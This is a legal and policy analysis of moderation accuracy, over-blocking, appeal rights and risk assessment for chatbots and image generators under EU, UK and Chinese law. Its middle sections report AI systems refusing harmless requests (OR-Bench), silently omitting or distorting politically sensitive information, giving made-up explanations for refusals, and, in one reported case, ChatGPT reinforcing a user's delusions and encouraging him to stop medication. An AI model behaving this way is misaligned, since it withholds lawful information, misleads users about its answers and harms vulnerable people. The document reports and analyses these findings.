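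A social network with a built-in image generator could therefore receive a notice, but an image generator that falls outside the Online Safety Act could not.

Ofcom explains that before issuing a notice, it must appoint a skilled person to report on the service and send the provider a warning notice, to which the provider can respond. It must then decide whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, considering how common the content is, how serious the harm is and what systems the service already has. Before requiring a specific tool, it must also consider free expression, privacy, journalism and whether something less intrusive would work. It can require the provider to use the tool for up to 36 months.

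Ofcom can only require a tool that it, or someone it appoints, has accredited as meeting minimum standards of accuracy. The government published these standards on 4 September 2026 in *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), from May, contains the draft on which it advised the government. The draft is based on four principles.

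| Principle | What the developer has to show | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | The tool detects the target content in tests on suitable data; results are consistent and, where possible, compared with expert judgement | 30% |
| Fairness | The developer has looked for bias against groups of people and reduced it; others can understand the tool's decisions | 30% |
| Robustness | The tool is secure, works reliably on different services and devices, recovers from failures and withstands attempts to deceive it | 30% |
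| Maintainability | The developer has plans for updates, quality checks, data management and customers' feedback | 10% |

#### How the scoring works

Each principle has several objectives, and the assessor asks questions about each one. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns five points, evidence with notable limitations earns one, and missing or misleading evidence earns none. The assessor then converts the points for each objective into a score out of 100.

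Under the draft, a tool needs a score of at least 80 for the objective on performance metrics, 40 for every other objective and 60 for each of the four principles. It also needs an overall score of 60, but a tool that meets the minimum for each principle will always reach this, because the overall score is a weighted average of the principle scores.

A score of 80 mainly reflects how good the developer's evidence is, and does not mean that the tool is right 80% of the time. Ofcom has published five sample questions for the performance objective. If the real assessment used the same number, a developer could earn up to 25 points and would need 20 to pass. Full marks on four questions would be enough, even with none on the fifth. A developer with full marks on three questions and one point on each of the others would have 17 points, a score of 68, and the tool would fail.

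The standard for full marks on the sample questions is high. For overall performance, an independent party must have verified the results. The developer must also test on large and varied data and show how false positives differ between types of content, languages and situations. Other questions cover unusual cases, performance over time, input quality (blurry images, for example) and how the tool handles uncertain predictions. A study lasting less than six months would earn only one point.

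Every developer must report the false positive rate. This requirement is sensible because the rate, unlike precision, does not depend on how much illegal material the developer put in the test data. But the draft sets no maximum rate. The image filter with a false positive rate of 1% might score well if its developer documented that rate thoroughly, even though about 99% of its flags would be wrong on a service where illegal pictures were as rare as in the example.

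Ofcom deals with this problem later, when it considers a notice for a particular service. At that stage, it expects to look at the tool's false positive rate again and may commission independent tests of whether the tool suits the service. This is the right time to consider how rare the target content is, since that varies greatly between services. Because these checks come after accreditation, accreditation alone gives users little assurance, and Ofcom stresses that accrediting a tool does not mean endorsing it.

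#### Why Ofcom chose an audit

In December 2024, Ofcom proposed to audit every tool's documentation. It also set out a possible extra stage for tools that passed, in which an independent assessor would have tested the performance of competing tools on the same data. Ofcom planned to set numerical thresholds for a list of metrics in that stage. The extra stage would have made the British scheme more like the Chinese one, except that an independent assessor, rather than the provider, would have chosen the data.

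By May 2026, Ofcom had decided to recommend only the audit, partly because of cost. The consultancy PUBLIC estimated the costs in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025).

| | Audit only | Audit and independent testing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the scheme | £233,000 to £1.8 million | £1.2 million to £9.3 million |
| Each later year of accreditation | £146,000 to £628,000 | £340,000 to £1.1 million |

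Much of the extra cost would come from the test data. A realistic test of a tool that detects abuse images needs real abuse images, which few organisations can legally hold, and a very secure place to store and use them. It also needs a large and varied collection of lawful material to measure false positives.

Developers might also have chosen not to apply for accreditation, which is voluntary, because independent tests would have made applying more expensive and complicated. If nobody obtained accreditation, Ofcom could not require the use of any existing tool. Ofcom accepts that suitable technology may not exist yet. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom has rejected compulsory tests only "for now".

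Several organisations wanted every tool to be tested on the same data. The National Crime Agency argued that this could build trust if the data included real abuse images, and it wanted a clear ratio of illegal to lawful material. Videntifier, which responded on hash-matching tools, suggested using named industry databases or a standard test database. Ofcom replied that if developers ran such tests themselves, it would be hard to tell whether they had done so honestly or had processed the data to improve the results.

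This is a good argument against letting developers test themselves on common data, but it applies at least as strongly to audits, where developers also choose the test data. Independent verification reduces the problem for developers who seek full marks, but an audit still cannot reliably show which of two tools is better. One developer may report a false positive rate of 0.5% on easy holiday photographs and another 2% on medical and family bath photographs, yet the second tool might make fewer mistakes on a real service.

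PUBLIC estimated that the scheme would take 6 to 14 months to set up, and that each accreditation could then take 4 to 9 months. If Ofcom started this work only when the government published the standards, no tool could be accredited before about July 2027.

### Publishing error rates in the EU

The Digital Services Act requires providers to report how accurate their automated moderation tools are, but it sets no pass rate and has no scored audit for them. Under Article 15(1)(e), providers' transparency reports must describe the tools and their purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and list any safeguards. Under Article 42(2)(c), designated services must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This could show, for example, that a filter works well in English but makes many errors in Maltese.

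Article 15 itself does not prescribe a formula for the error rate. In the example of a million pictures, the filter sorts 10,000 incorrectly, so the provider could report an error rate of 1%. It could also report 99% by counting only the pictures the filter flagged. Readers can compare two providers only if both explain what they counted.

The result also depends on how the provider finds its mistakes. If it counts only successful appeals, its error rate will look low because most users don't appeal, especially when they can try another prompt. A better method is to have people check a random sample of what the filter blocked, which gives a fair estimate of precision.

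Recall is much harder to estimate from ordinary use. In the example, the filter lets through 989,902 pictures, one of which is illegal. Reviewers who checked a random 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Providers therefore need deliberately difficult test prompts to measure recall, as OpenAI used for Images 2.0. The result depends on who wrote the prompts, so a report that gives recall without describing the test is not very informative.

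If the definition of content moderation in Article 3(t) doesn't cover output filters, these reports would show users how often the service wrongly rejects a request, but not how often it wrongly withholds a finished answer.

Publishing a high error rate does not in itself break Article 15. But the Commission could use the figure as evidence that a designated service's measures against systemic risks are ineffective. Under Recital 26 of the Act, providers that voluntarily search for illegal content should also take reasonable steps to make their automated tools reliable and keep errors as low as possible. The recital is not binding, but it can influence how much care a court expects under Article 7.

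Google asked Ofcom to base its accreditation scheme on metrics that platforms already have to collect under Articles 15 and 42. Ofcom agreed that developers could submit these metrics as evidence. The EU only requires companies to publish them, but Ofcom could use them in deciding whether a company's tool qualifies for compulsory use in Britain.

### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The AI Act contains a general accuracy duty, but it seldom applies to moderation. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing, but not screening a chatbot's prompts or answers for illegal content.

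Some filters may still count as high-risk. A chatbot that assesses job applicants can be high-risk as a whole, including a filter that removes some of the applicants' answers before the assessment. A moderation tool that infers people's ethnicity from their faces could also be high-risk because of how it uses biometric data. But the duties for uses on the list, including recruitment and biometrics, do not apply until December 2027.

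For most image generators, the ban on intimate and child abuse images has more influence on how accurate moderation must be. Its requirement to "reliably prevent" such material is a qualitative test of how much the whole system lets through. It sets no limit on false positives, so a provider could comply with a filter that also blocked harmless images, such as all holiday photographs taken on a beach.

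## Protection against blocking lawful content

Over-blocking means preventing people from sharing or receiving lawful content, such as beach photographs. It often happens because a tool or a reviewer makes a mistake, but it can also happen because a provider's own rules are stricter than the law. Providers are mostly free to set such rules, so the law tends to protect users by regulating how providers apply them.

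Suppose a teacher is preparing a lesson on how extremist groups recruit teenagers. She posts a handout on a social network, which wrongly removes it as terrorist propaganda. The network can restore the post. She then asks a chatbot to explain the recruiters' usual tactics, and it wrongly refuses. There is nothing to restore, but she knows her request was refused and can rephrase it. Another chatbot writes the explanation but leaves out the most effective tactics without telling her. A silently altered answer like this may be the hardest of the three failures to notice and contest, because nothing shows her that the answer is incomplete.

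### What EU law gives a ChatGPT user

Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act applies to every intermediary service, including search engines. When a provider enforces the restrictions in its terms on information that users provide, it must act in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A prompt is such information, so the teacher could argue that a provider breaches Article 14(4) if it rejects her question merely because it contains the word "recruit". The argument is weaker if an output filter withholds a finished answer, because the model's output may not count as information provided by a user. Article 14(4) also does not entitle her to an explanation, an appeal or a decision by a certain date.

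Those rights come from three other articles, which apply to fewer services.

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a clear and specific statement of reasons if it removes or demotes the user's content, or suspends the service or the user's account, because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must set out the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the ways to challenge the decision. The host does not have to send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user.

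Article 20 applies to online platforms, except small ones. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's own system. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so the platform cannot leave them entirely to software. If a complaint shows that the original moderation decision was unjustified, the platform must reverse it.

Article 21 lets users of the same platforms take the dispute to an independent body that a national authority has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. But the decision does not bind the platform, so a user may still have to go to court if the platform refuses to comply.

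Articles 17, 20 and 21 do not apply to a service just because it is a search engine, even one in the strictest tier. ChatGPT's designation therefore gave its users no new right to appeal. Their rights under these articles depend on whether the relevant part of ChatGPT is also a hosting service or a platform.

| What happens | Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Complaint and outside settlement (Articles 20 and 21) |
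|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refuses a request | Probably not | No |
| An output filter deletes a finished answer | Probably not, because the user did not provide it | No |
| ChatGPT leaves something out of an answer | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI disables the link to a shared conversation | Arguably yes | Probably not, if sharing a link does not make the conversation public |
| OpenAI closes an account because of its prompts | Yes, if it hosts the prompts | Doubtful, unless the decision also concerns a platform function |
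| OpenAI removes a user's custom GPT from its public store | Yes | Yes, if the store is an online platform |

The best argument for requiring reasons after a refusal is that Article 17 also covers suspending a service "in part". That wording would cover a user who loses access to image generation for a week, but it is hard to apply to a single refusal, since the user can ask something else a moment later.

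The teacher has some remedies. Article 12 requires intermediaries to give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. She can also complain to her national Digital Services Coordinator that the provider has broken Article 14(4). Article 54 allows her to claim compensation for any loss the breach caused, although it is seldom possible to prove that a refused question caused a loss.

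Users are in a much stronger position when a service hides their posts than when it gives them an incomplete answer in a private chat. In *Mekić v X* (2024), a district court in Amsterdam ruled that X had breached Articles 12 and 17. X had limited the visibility of a Dutch user's account after its systems wrongly linked a post about EU policy on child abuse material to such material. It did not tell him, and he found out because other people had trouble finding his account. Unlike a user in a private chat, he had posts on a hosting service, and other users could notice that something was wrong.

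Chatbots could easily give a reason for each refusal, and many already do. But the model may have no information about which filter stopped a request, and its explanation can be plausible but made up. To be useful, a right to reasons would have to require the provider to report what its system recorded rather than rely on the model's explanation.

### British duties on expression and complaints

Section 22 of the Online Safety Act requires user-to-user services to have "particular regard" to users' freedom of expression within the law when they choose and apply safety measures. Section 33 places a similar duty on search services. Neither duty requires a particular result. A provider meets its duty if it follows the safeguards for expression in Ofcom's codes, so the quality of those safeguards matters a good deal.

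User-to-user services must also have an easy-to-use complaints procedure that leads to appropriate action. Users can complain if a service removes their post or restricts their account because it considers their content illegal. The teacher could therefore complain if the network removed her handout as terrorist propaganda. This general right would not apply if the network removed it under a house rule against "disturbing content", even though the effect on her would be the same.

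For search services, the right to challenge a removal belongs mainly to the people responsible for websites that are removed from the results or ranked lower. Search users can complain that the service is neglecting its duty on freedom of expression, but they have no specific right to have a refused question reconsidered. ChatGPT's British users are in much the same position when they use its search function. Users of standalone chatbots that fall outside the Online Safety Act have no rights under it. Britain also has no equivalent of Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, and Ofcom does not decide individual disputes.

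The largest user-to-user services, known as Category 1, will also have to assess how their safety measures affect freedom of expression and privacy, and publish the results. The law firm Wiggin (2026) describes Ofcom's July 2026 consultation on these and other additional duties, including those on complaints.

### Are Ofcom's accuracy criteria clear enough to be law?

Ofcom's 2025 proposals for proactive technology left providers to find an "appropriate balance" between catching illegal content and flagging lawful content. In the article that SCL published, the lawyer Graham Smith argues that rules this flexible may violate the European Convention on Human Rights, however good their purpose. His argument runs as follows:

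1. A platform that blocks a user's post to comply with the Act interferes with her freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the Convention protects.
2. Such an interference must be "prescribed by law". The rules must be precise enough for people to foresee their effect with reasonable certainty, and must not leave the outcome to the will of whoever applies them.
3. The Act makes platforms judge whether posts are illegal. Users must therefore be able to foresee how platforms will make that judgement, as well as what the criminal law forbids.
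4. Ofcom's criteria let each provider decide how accurate its tool should be, how many false positives it can accept and how many flagged posts people should check.
5. Two similar providers could therefore treat the same lawful post differently, and Ofcom itself expected "significant variation" between services.
6. Users cannot foresee with reasonable certainty whether a provider will block a lawful post, so the criteria fail the test.

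If this is right, a court would not need to ask whether the measures are proportionate. Smith adds that a court could hardly judge proportionality without knowing how much lawful speech the measures would block. He wants more from Ofcom than a number, because a strict numerical rule could pass the "prescribed by law" test and still be disproportionate.

Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, describes the relationship between regulator, platform and user as a triangle. Schedule 4 of the Act protects platforms by requiring measures in a code to be "sufficiently clear" and detailed for providers to understand them. The Act contains no equivalent provision for users, whose protection has to come from the Convention.

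The third and fifth premises are the easiest to challenge. Platforms already have different rules and make different mistakes, and nobody can predict exactly what each one will remove. Smith would answer that the state is responsible for the mistakes it causes by imposing duties, but it is difficult to separate these from the mistakes a platform would have made anyway.

The case law also gives Ofcom some flexibility. Smith relies on Lord Sumption's judgments in *Catt*, about police records on a protester, and *Gallagher*, about the disclosure of old convictions. Lord Sumption accepted in *Catt* that principles can satisfy the legality test if people can apply them predictably, and he found that the schemes in both cases passed. But those schemes governed public authorities, whereas Ofcom's proposals would have relied on many private companies, each choosing its own settings.

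In its reply, as quoted by SCL, Ofcom mainly argued that the interference was proportionate, given the seriousness of the harms, the requirement that tools be accurate, effective and free of bias, and the safeguards in its other measures. Smith's main question was whether Ofcom's criteria were precise enough. Ofcom noted that an interference must be lawful, but assumed that its criteria were precise enough without discussing the point in any depth.

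Smith also doubts that the tools can judge many offences from a post alone. An investment advertisement can look the same whether or not the seller intends to pay anyone back. He notes that the proposals treated a flag as "reason to suspect" illegality, while the Act requires "reasonable grounds to infer" it. Careful review could establish those grounds, but the proposals did not require people to review every flagged post.

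#### What changed in November 2026

Ofcom's decisions, announced on 16 November, weaken Smith's objection because Ofcom recommends detecting only one type of previously unseen content, child abuse images. Judging whether a picture shows child abuse usually requires less outside context than judging whether an advertisement is fraudulent, although family bath photographs and pictures of young-looking adults will still cause mistakes. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists the new code as "Proactive Technologies (unknown content)" and limits it to user-to-user services, which excludes search services.

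The narrower scope reduces the problem but does not answer Smith's argument, because Ofcom's announcement sets no maximum rate of false positives. The argument will matter again when Ofcom consults on other harms in spring 2027.

Another measure in the package affects lawful posts more mildly. According to Murray, services should protect children from suspected illegal content in their recommendation feeds while it is being assessed. A lawful post can therefore temporarily lose part of its audience even if the final decision is correct, and for a news video about a riot, a two-day delay may be almost as bad as removal.

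The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that when Ofcom adopted its crisis response measure, it also accepted that moderation errors might increase during a crisis, but considered the measure proportionate to the danger. Ofcom stressed that the measure concerns how companies organise their response and does not require them to remove particular content.

#### Does the argument extend to chatbots?

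Smith writes about users' posts, but when a chatbot refuses a request, the user mainly loses the chance to receive information. Article 10 protects receiving information as well as sharing it. *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* (Huq, 2026) starts its discussion of English law from an American case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy had died by suicide after becoming emotionally attached to a chatbot, and his mother sued its developer. In May 2025 a Florida court allowed the developer to rely on its users' right to receive information, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

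A user's interest in an answer may therefore deserve protection even if the model has no freedom of expression. But the Convention mainly restricts public authorities, so the teacher would have little chance of using Article 10 against a company that refused to answer her question under its own policy. Her case would be stronger if the company had added the filter to comply with a British regulation. Companies may start doing this once the planned rules on AI services exist.

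### Complaints and compulsory answers in China

China's Interim Measures require providers to offer convenient channels for complaints, publish their procedure and time limits, and tell people the result. According to CSET's translation of standard GB/T 45654-2025, the channels can include telephone, email, text messages or a window in the service. Providers set their own time limits.

Users could object to a refusal through these channels, but the standard does not require the provider to give reasons, restore an answer or submit to outside review. Nothing in it suggests that the channels were meant to address over-blocking. The monitoring staff who analyse complaints also follow changes in national policy, so the system is much better suited to a complaint that a chatbot insulted a national hero than to a complaint that it refused to discuss a protest.

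The 5% limit on refusing test questions that a model should answer seems more protective because it discourages blanket refusals, but a model can still pass while refusing every question on one subject. Of the 500 questions required in the test bank, only 260 have set subjects (20 on each of 13), and the provider can choose the subjects of the other 240. If the bank includes only 20 questions on ethnicity, a random test of 300 questions will contain about 12 of them. A model that refused all 12 and nothing else would have a refusal rate of 4% and pass.

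More importantly, the limit counts only refusals and does not measure whether answers are complete or candid. If someone asks about the famine of 1959 to 1961, an answer that mentions bad weather but omits the government's policies does not count as a refusal. A separate provision calls for measures to make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which helps with subjects like chemistry but does little to protect unpopular views of history.

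The answer must also avoid the standard's listed risks, which include harming the national image. Heroic martyrs are a compulsory subject, but insulting or slandering them is a crime in China. The easiest way for a developer to meet both demands is to train the model to give a short, respectful answer. The rule against refusals may therefore lead developers to replace some refusals with answers altered without the user's knowledge.

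### Measuring refusals and censorship

Researchers have tested for both problems, though refusals are much easier to count than omissions.

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refuse harmless requests. They used language models to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound dangerous, and other models to check that the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, including about 1,000 particularly difficult ones. They tested 32 models from eight families, using truly harmful prompts for comparison. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts generally also rejected more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9 (1 would mean identical rankings).

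The results are good evidence that the trade-off is common, but not that it is unavoidable, since a few models did better than the trend. Automated checks can also mislabel borderline requests. Ordinary users rarely ask the kind of questions that researchers designed to sound dangerous, so the results do not show how often people face wrongful refusals in daily use. Most of the models are also now old.

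In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on human rights reports, individually blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the authorities had censored on social media. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter on average and more often inaccurate. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

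The 36% rate comes from deliberately sensitive questions, so it does not measure how often DeepSeek refuses its users' questions in general. The questions about Chinese politics also do not show how American models handle subjects that their own developers find awkward. But the difference between the two groups is too large to be explained by ordinary variation between products. The inaccurate answers matter at least as much as the refusals, because a reader who had never heard of Liu would have no reason to doubt the answer.

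In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara looked for omissions more directly by giving DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and comparing the reasoning it displayed before each answer with the answer itself. Sensitive information, particularly references to government accountability, transparency and collective action by citizens, often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. Some answers also contained language close to state propaganda.

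This design comes closest to detecting a silently altered answer, because it shows that the model had produced the missing information moments earlier. But any good answer leaves out much of the reasoning behind it, so running the same test on equally long answers about uncontroversial subjects would help separate censorship from ordinary editing.

#### Can regulation explain the results?

None of these experiments can show that a particular law caused its results. *OR-Bench* compares products whose developers chose different safety policies, which they could have done without any legal duty. OpenAI's test of GPT-4o image generation comes closer to showing cause and effect, because adding model refusals made the system reject more permitted requests. But the test does not show why OpenAI added the refusals.

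Pan and Xu have the best evidence that government policy plays some part in Chinese models' refusal to answer sensitive questions. They found a larger gap between Chinese and American models than between Chinese and English questions put to the same model. If Chinese models refused only because they had learned from a censored Chinese internet, switching the questions to English should have made a large difference. The finding suggests that Chinese developers made deliberate choices, though it does not show whether they were following the Interim Measures, responding to informal instructions or protecting themselves from trouble.

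It does not measure the effect of GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect only in November 2025. Several of the Chinese models were older, and Chinese internet companies had censored political content for decades before any of these rules existed.

A stronger study would compare versions of the same model that differ only in the rules they must follow, or test one service before and after a new duty begins. Researchers could study ChatGPT's additional EU duties this way, asking it the same lawful questions from inside and outside the EU, before and after the duties begin, and checking the answers for omissions as well as refusals. But OpenAI might apply one cautious policy everywhere, which would hide the effect of European law because answers outside the EU would change too.

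## Risk assessment

All four laws require some providers to assess risks and keep records of the assessment, but they differ so much in what they count as a risk that one assessment will seldom satisfy two of them.

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act | Online Safety Act | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Provider of a designated service | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Provider of a user-to-user or search service | Provider of a service that needs a filing |
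| What | The service, related systems and how people use them | The model | The service | Training data, model and service |
| Harms | Illegal content and broad effects on rights, elections, health and minors | Large-scale harm from the most capable models | Illegal content, and content harmful to children | 31 listed risks |
| When | Before the duties begin, yearly, and before critical new functions | Before release and throughout the model's life | At the start, with regular reviews, and before significant changes | Before launch and after important model updates |
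| What follows | Mitigation | Mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Proportionate safety measures | Corrections, filing and official tests |

### The Digital Services Act

Article 34 requires providers of designated services to assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of their services. The text from the Council of the EU lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
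- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, media pluralism and children's rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The first assessment is due when the additional duties begin, which for ChatGPT is around the turn of the year. The provider must repeat it at least once a year and before introducing any function "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks.

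Providers have to consider how severe and probable each harm is. Recital 79 suggests looking at how many people the harm could affect and whether it could be undone. A chatbot that occasionally tells people to stop taking a necessary medicine is therefore more worrying than one that often gives bad recipes.

The assessment must cover the provider's own moderation. Freedom of expression is one of the listed rights, so over-blocking is also a risk, and a stricter filter can reduce one listed risk while increasing another. Providers must also consider regional and linguistic differences, so testing only in English would not be enough.

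Article 35 then requires the provider to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These can include redesigning the service, improving moderation, testing its algorithms or introducing age checks. The provider must consider how each measure affects fundamental rights. Compliance officers who are independent of the product teams must check this work, and their head reports directly to the company's management. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

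A provider doesn't have to publish its risk assessment until three months after it receives the corresponding audit report, and it may remove confidential information. If ChatGPT's first audit takes a full year, its first assessment might not appear until spring 2028. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the documents that other services publish as long, legalistic and often hard to understand.

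#### The Temu decision

On 28 May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the assessment from 2024:

1. Temu relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own service.
2. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
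3. It did not properly examine how its recommendations and its promotion through influencers could spread those products.

The Commission had its own evidence from customs and product safety authorities, and from an independent organisation that bought products on Temu and tested them. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained illegal levels of chemicals or had small parts that could suffocate a child.

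The breach was the poor assessment itself, so a provider cannot defend itself merely by citing some safety measures. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that Temu disagreed with the decision. The company had until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting the faults. According to the timeline in PPC Land (2026), the fine came almost exactly two years after Temu's designation.

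A chatbot provider would repeat Temu's first mistake if it wrote only that language models sometimes invent facts. It would need to know how often its own chatbot does so, on which subjects and in which languages. The Commission could check the provider's estimate by asking the chatbot test questions, much as its testers bought chargers. An electrical test of a charger gives a clear result, but experts may disagree about whether an answer harms public debate, so underestimated risks will be harder to prove for some of the listed harms than for others.

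#### Sources, minors and elections

How ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources affects which publishers people read. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover this as a risk to media pluralism. Lorente and Gardhouse cite estimates that ChatGPT sent users to news websites 25 million times from January to May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. They also cite research in which Google users were about half as likely to click on a link when they saw an AI summary.

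Neither figure shows whether publishers gain or lose readers overall, because some people who follow a link from ChatGPT would otherwise have found the site through a search engine. OpenAI could learn more by sampling questions about the news, recording which publishers the answers cite, and checking whether the cited pages support the answers. If a few large publishers dominated the citations, OpenAI could show more sources. Favouring outlets that it considers reliable might improve accuracy but make small publishers even less visible.

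Testing a chatbot's answers one at a time can miss the main danger to minors. In November 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed its "rabbit hole effect", in which the app repeatedly recommends similar videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that these videos can be about sadness, isolation or body image. A chatbot can similarly keep returning to such themes in a long conversation with a lonely teenager, even if each answer would pass an output filter on its own.

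OpenAI would therefore need to test long conversations as well as single questions. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation of a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable user's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. One case cannot show how common the problem is, but severity also matters under Article 34. Possible measures include age checks, parental controls and directing users to human help. Whether OpenAI must assess conversations that involve no search depends partly on whether chat is a "related system", which is unresolved.

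Election information is easier to test. A wrong registration deadline is usually not illegal content, but it can stop someone from voting. OpenAI could compare the chatbot's answers with official information in every country with an upcoming election, including in less widely spoken languages. Commission guidelines from 2024 recommend that generative AI services base election information on reliable sources and warn users about possible errors. Refusing all questions about elections would prevent wrong answers but also withhold useful, lawful information.

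Lorente and Gardhouse also worry that single fluent answers may gradually discourage people from comparing sources and thinking critically about politics. This is plausible but much harder to measure than a wrong date, and a provider could not establish it from a set of test questions.

A model update can change answers on all these subjects without adding a visible feature. Slaughter and May (2026) note that such frequent changes may make risk assessment more continuous for AI companies than for older platforms, and that there is little guidance. Assessing every small update would be impractical, but an annual assessment could describe a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

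### The AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act regulates the model, not the service that people use. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the risk must also significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale, for example through products that other companies build on the model.

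The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, as Tech Policy Press' *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* explains. That is 100 times the Commission's rule-of-thumb threshold for identifying a general-purpose model. The provider must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model does not pose systemic risks. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends.

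Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) reproduces the main duties. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

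The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Following it is voluntary, but activeMind.legal's *Article 55* shows the alternative: a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised European standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance to the Commission. Signatories must always assess four risks:

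- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

For each risk, signatories decide in advance what level is acceptable and test the model against it. They report the results to the AI Office before release and update the report at least every six months for their most capable models.

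The risk assessment required by Article 55 of the EU AI Act has little to do with everyday illegal content. Small, freely available models can make a fake nude of a colleague or falsely say that someone was convicted of fraud, so these risks are hardly specific to the most capable models. Both can seriously harm a person without being systemic risks under Article 55.

The distinction is not absolute, because the definition includes harm to fundamental rights and signatories to the code are expected to look for risks beyond the four. The code's examples include child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. A provider might therefore have to treat the mass production of such images as a systemic risk if its model made them much easier to produce. But the code does not require every signatory to test for this risk, whereas it does require every signatory to test for risks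 from biological weapons.

#### Models inside designated services

The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act overlap when a large model is part of a designated service, as in ChatGPT. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, the risk rules of the Digital Services Act apply to such a model. The provider "should be presumed" to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks appear that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

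This presumption could spare OpenAI from assessing the same election risks twice, but it appears in a recital, which cannot by itself exempt a provider from Article 55. The presumption applies only to the extent that the model is part of the designated service, and OpenAI also sells access to its models to other developers.

Loss of control is not among the risks in Article 34, so OpenAI would have to assess it under the AI Act. Article 34 does include public security, so OpenAI could argue that its assessment of ChatGPT already covers biological weapons. But testing ChatGPT's answers with all filters active would not show what someone who stole the model could do with it. The safer reading is that the presumption covers a risk only where the provider has assessed substantially the same danger.

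Under Recital 118, meeting the AI Act's risk assessment duties does not create a presumption that a company also meets those of the Digital Services Act. A thorough AI Act assessment of cyberattacks and biological weapons would give the Commission almost no information about how ChatGPT affects publishers or teenagers.

### The Online Safety Act

UK law requires every user-to-user and search service it covers, including small ones, to assess the risk from illegal content. Existing services had to finish their assessments by 16 March 2025, and new ones have three months. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess the risk from legal content that is harmful to them, such as pornography, bullying and material that encourages eating disorders. It must consider each age group separately, because a joke about dieting may affect a 13-year-old differently from a 17-year-old.

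Ofcom recommends a method with four steps:

1. Identify the kinds of content to assess, and use Ofcom's risk profiles to find features of the service that make harm more likely.
2. Judge the likelihood and impact of each kind of harm, and rate the risk as high, medium, low or negligible.
3. Choose safety measures, put them in place and record the results.
4. Report internally on the risks, and review the assessment at least once a year.

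All providers should use basic evidence such as complaints, past incidents and information about their users. Larger and riskier services may also need product tests, outside experts or independent research. A provider must carry out a further assessment before making a significant change to the design or operation of its service.

Many measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm, so a provider that rates its risk of intimate image abuse as low may avoid some of the measures against it. This makes the British assessment more immediately useful than a general report, but it also gives providers a reason to underestimate their risks.

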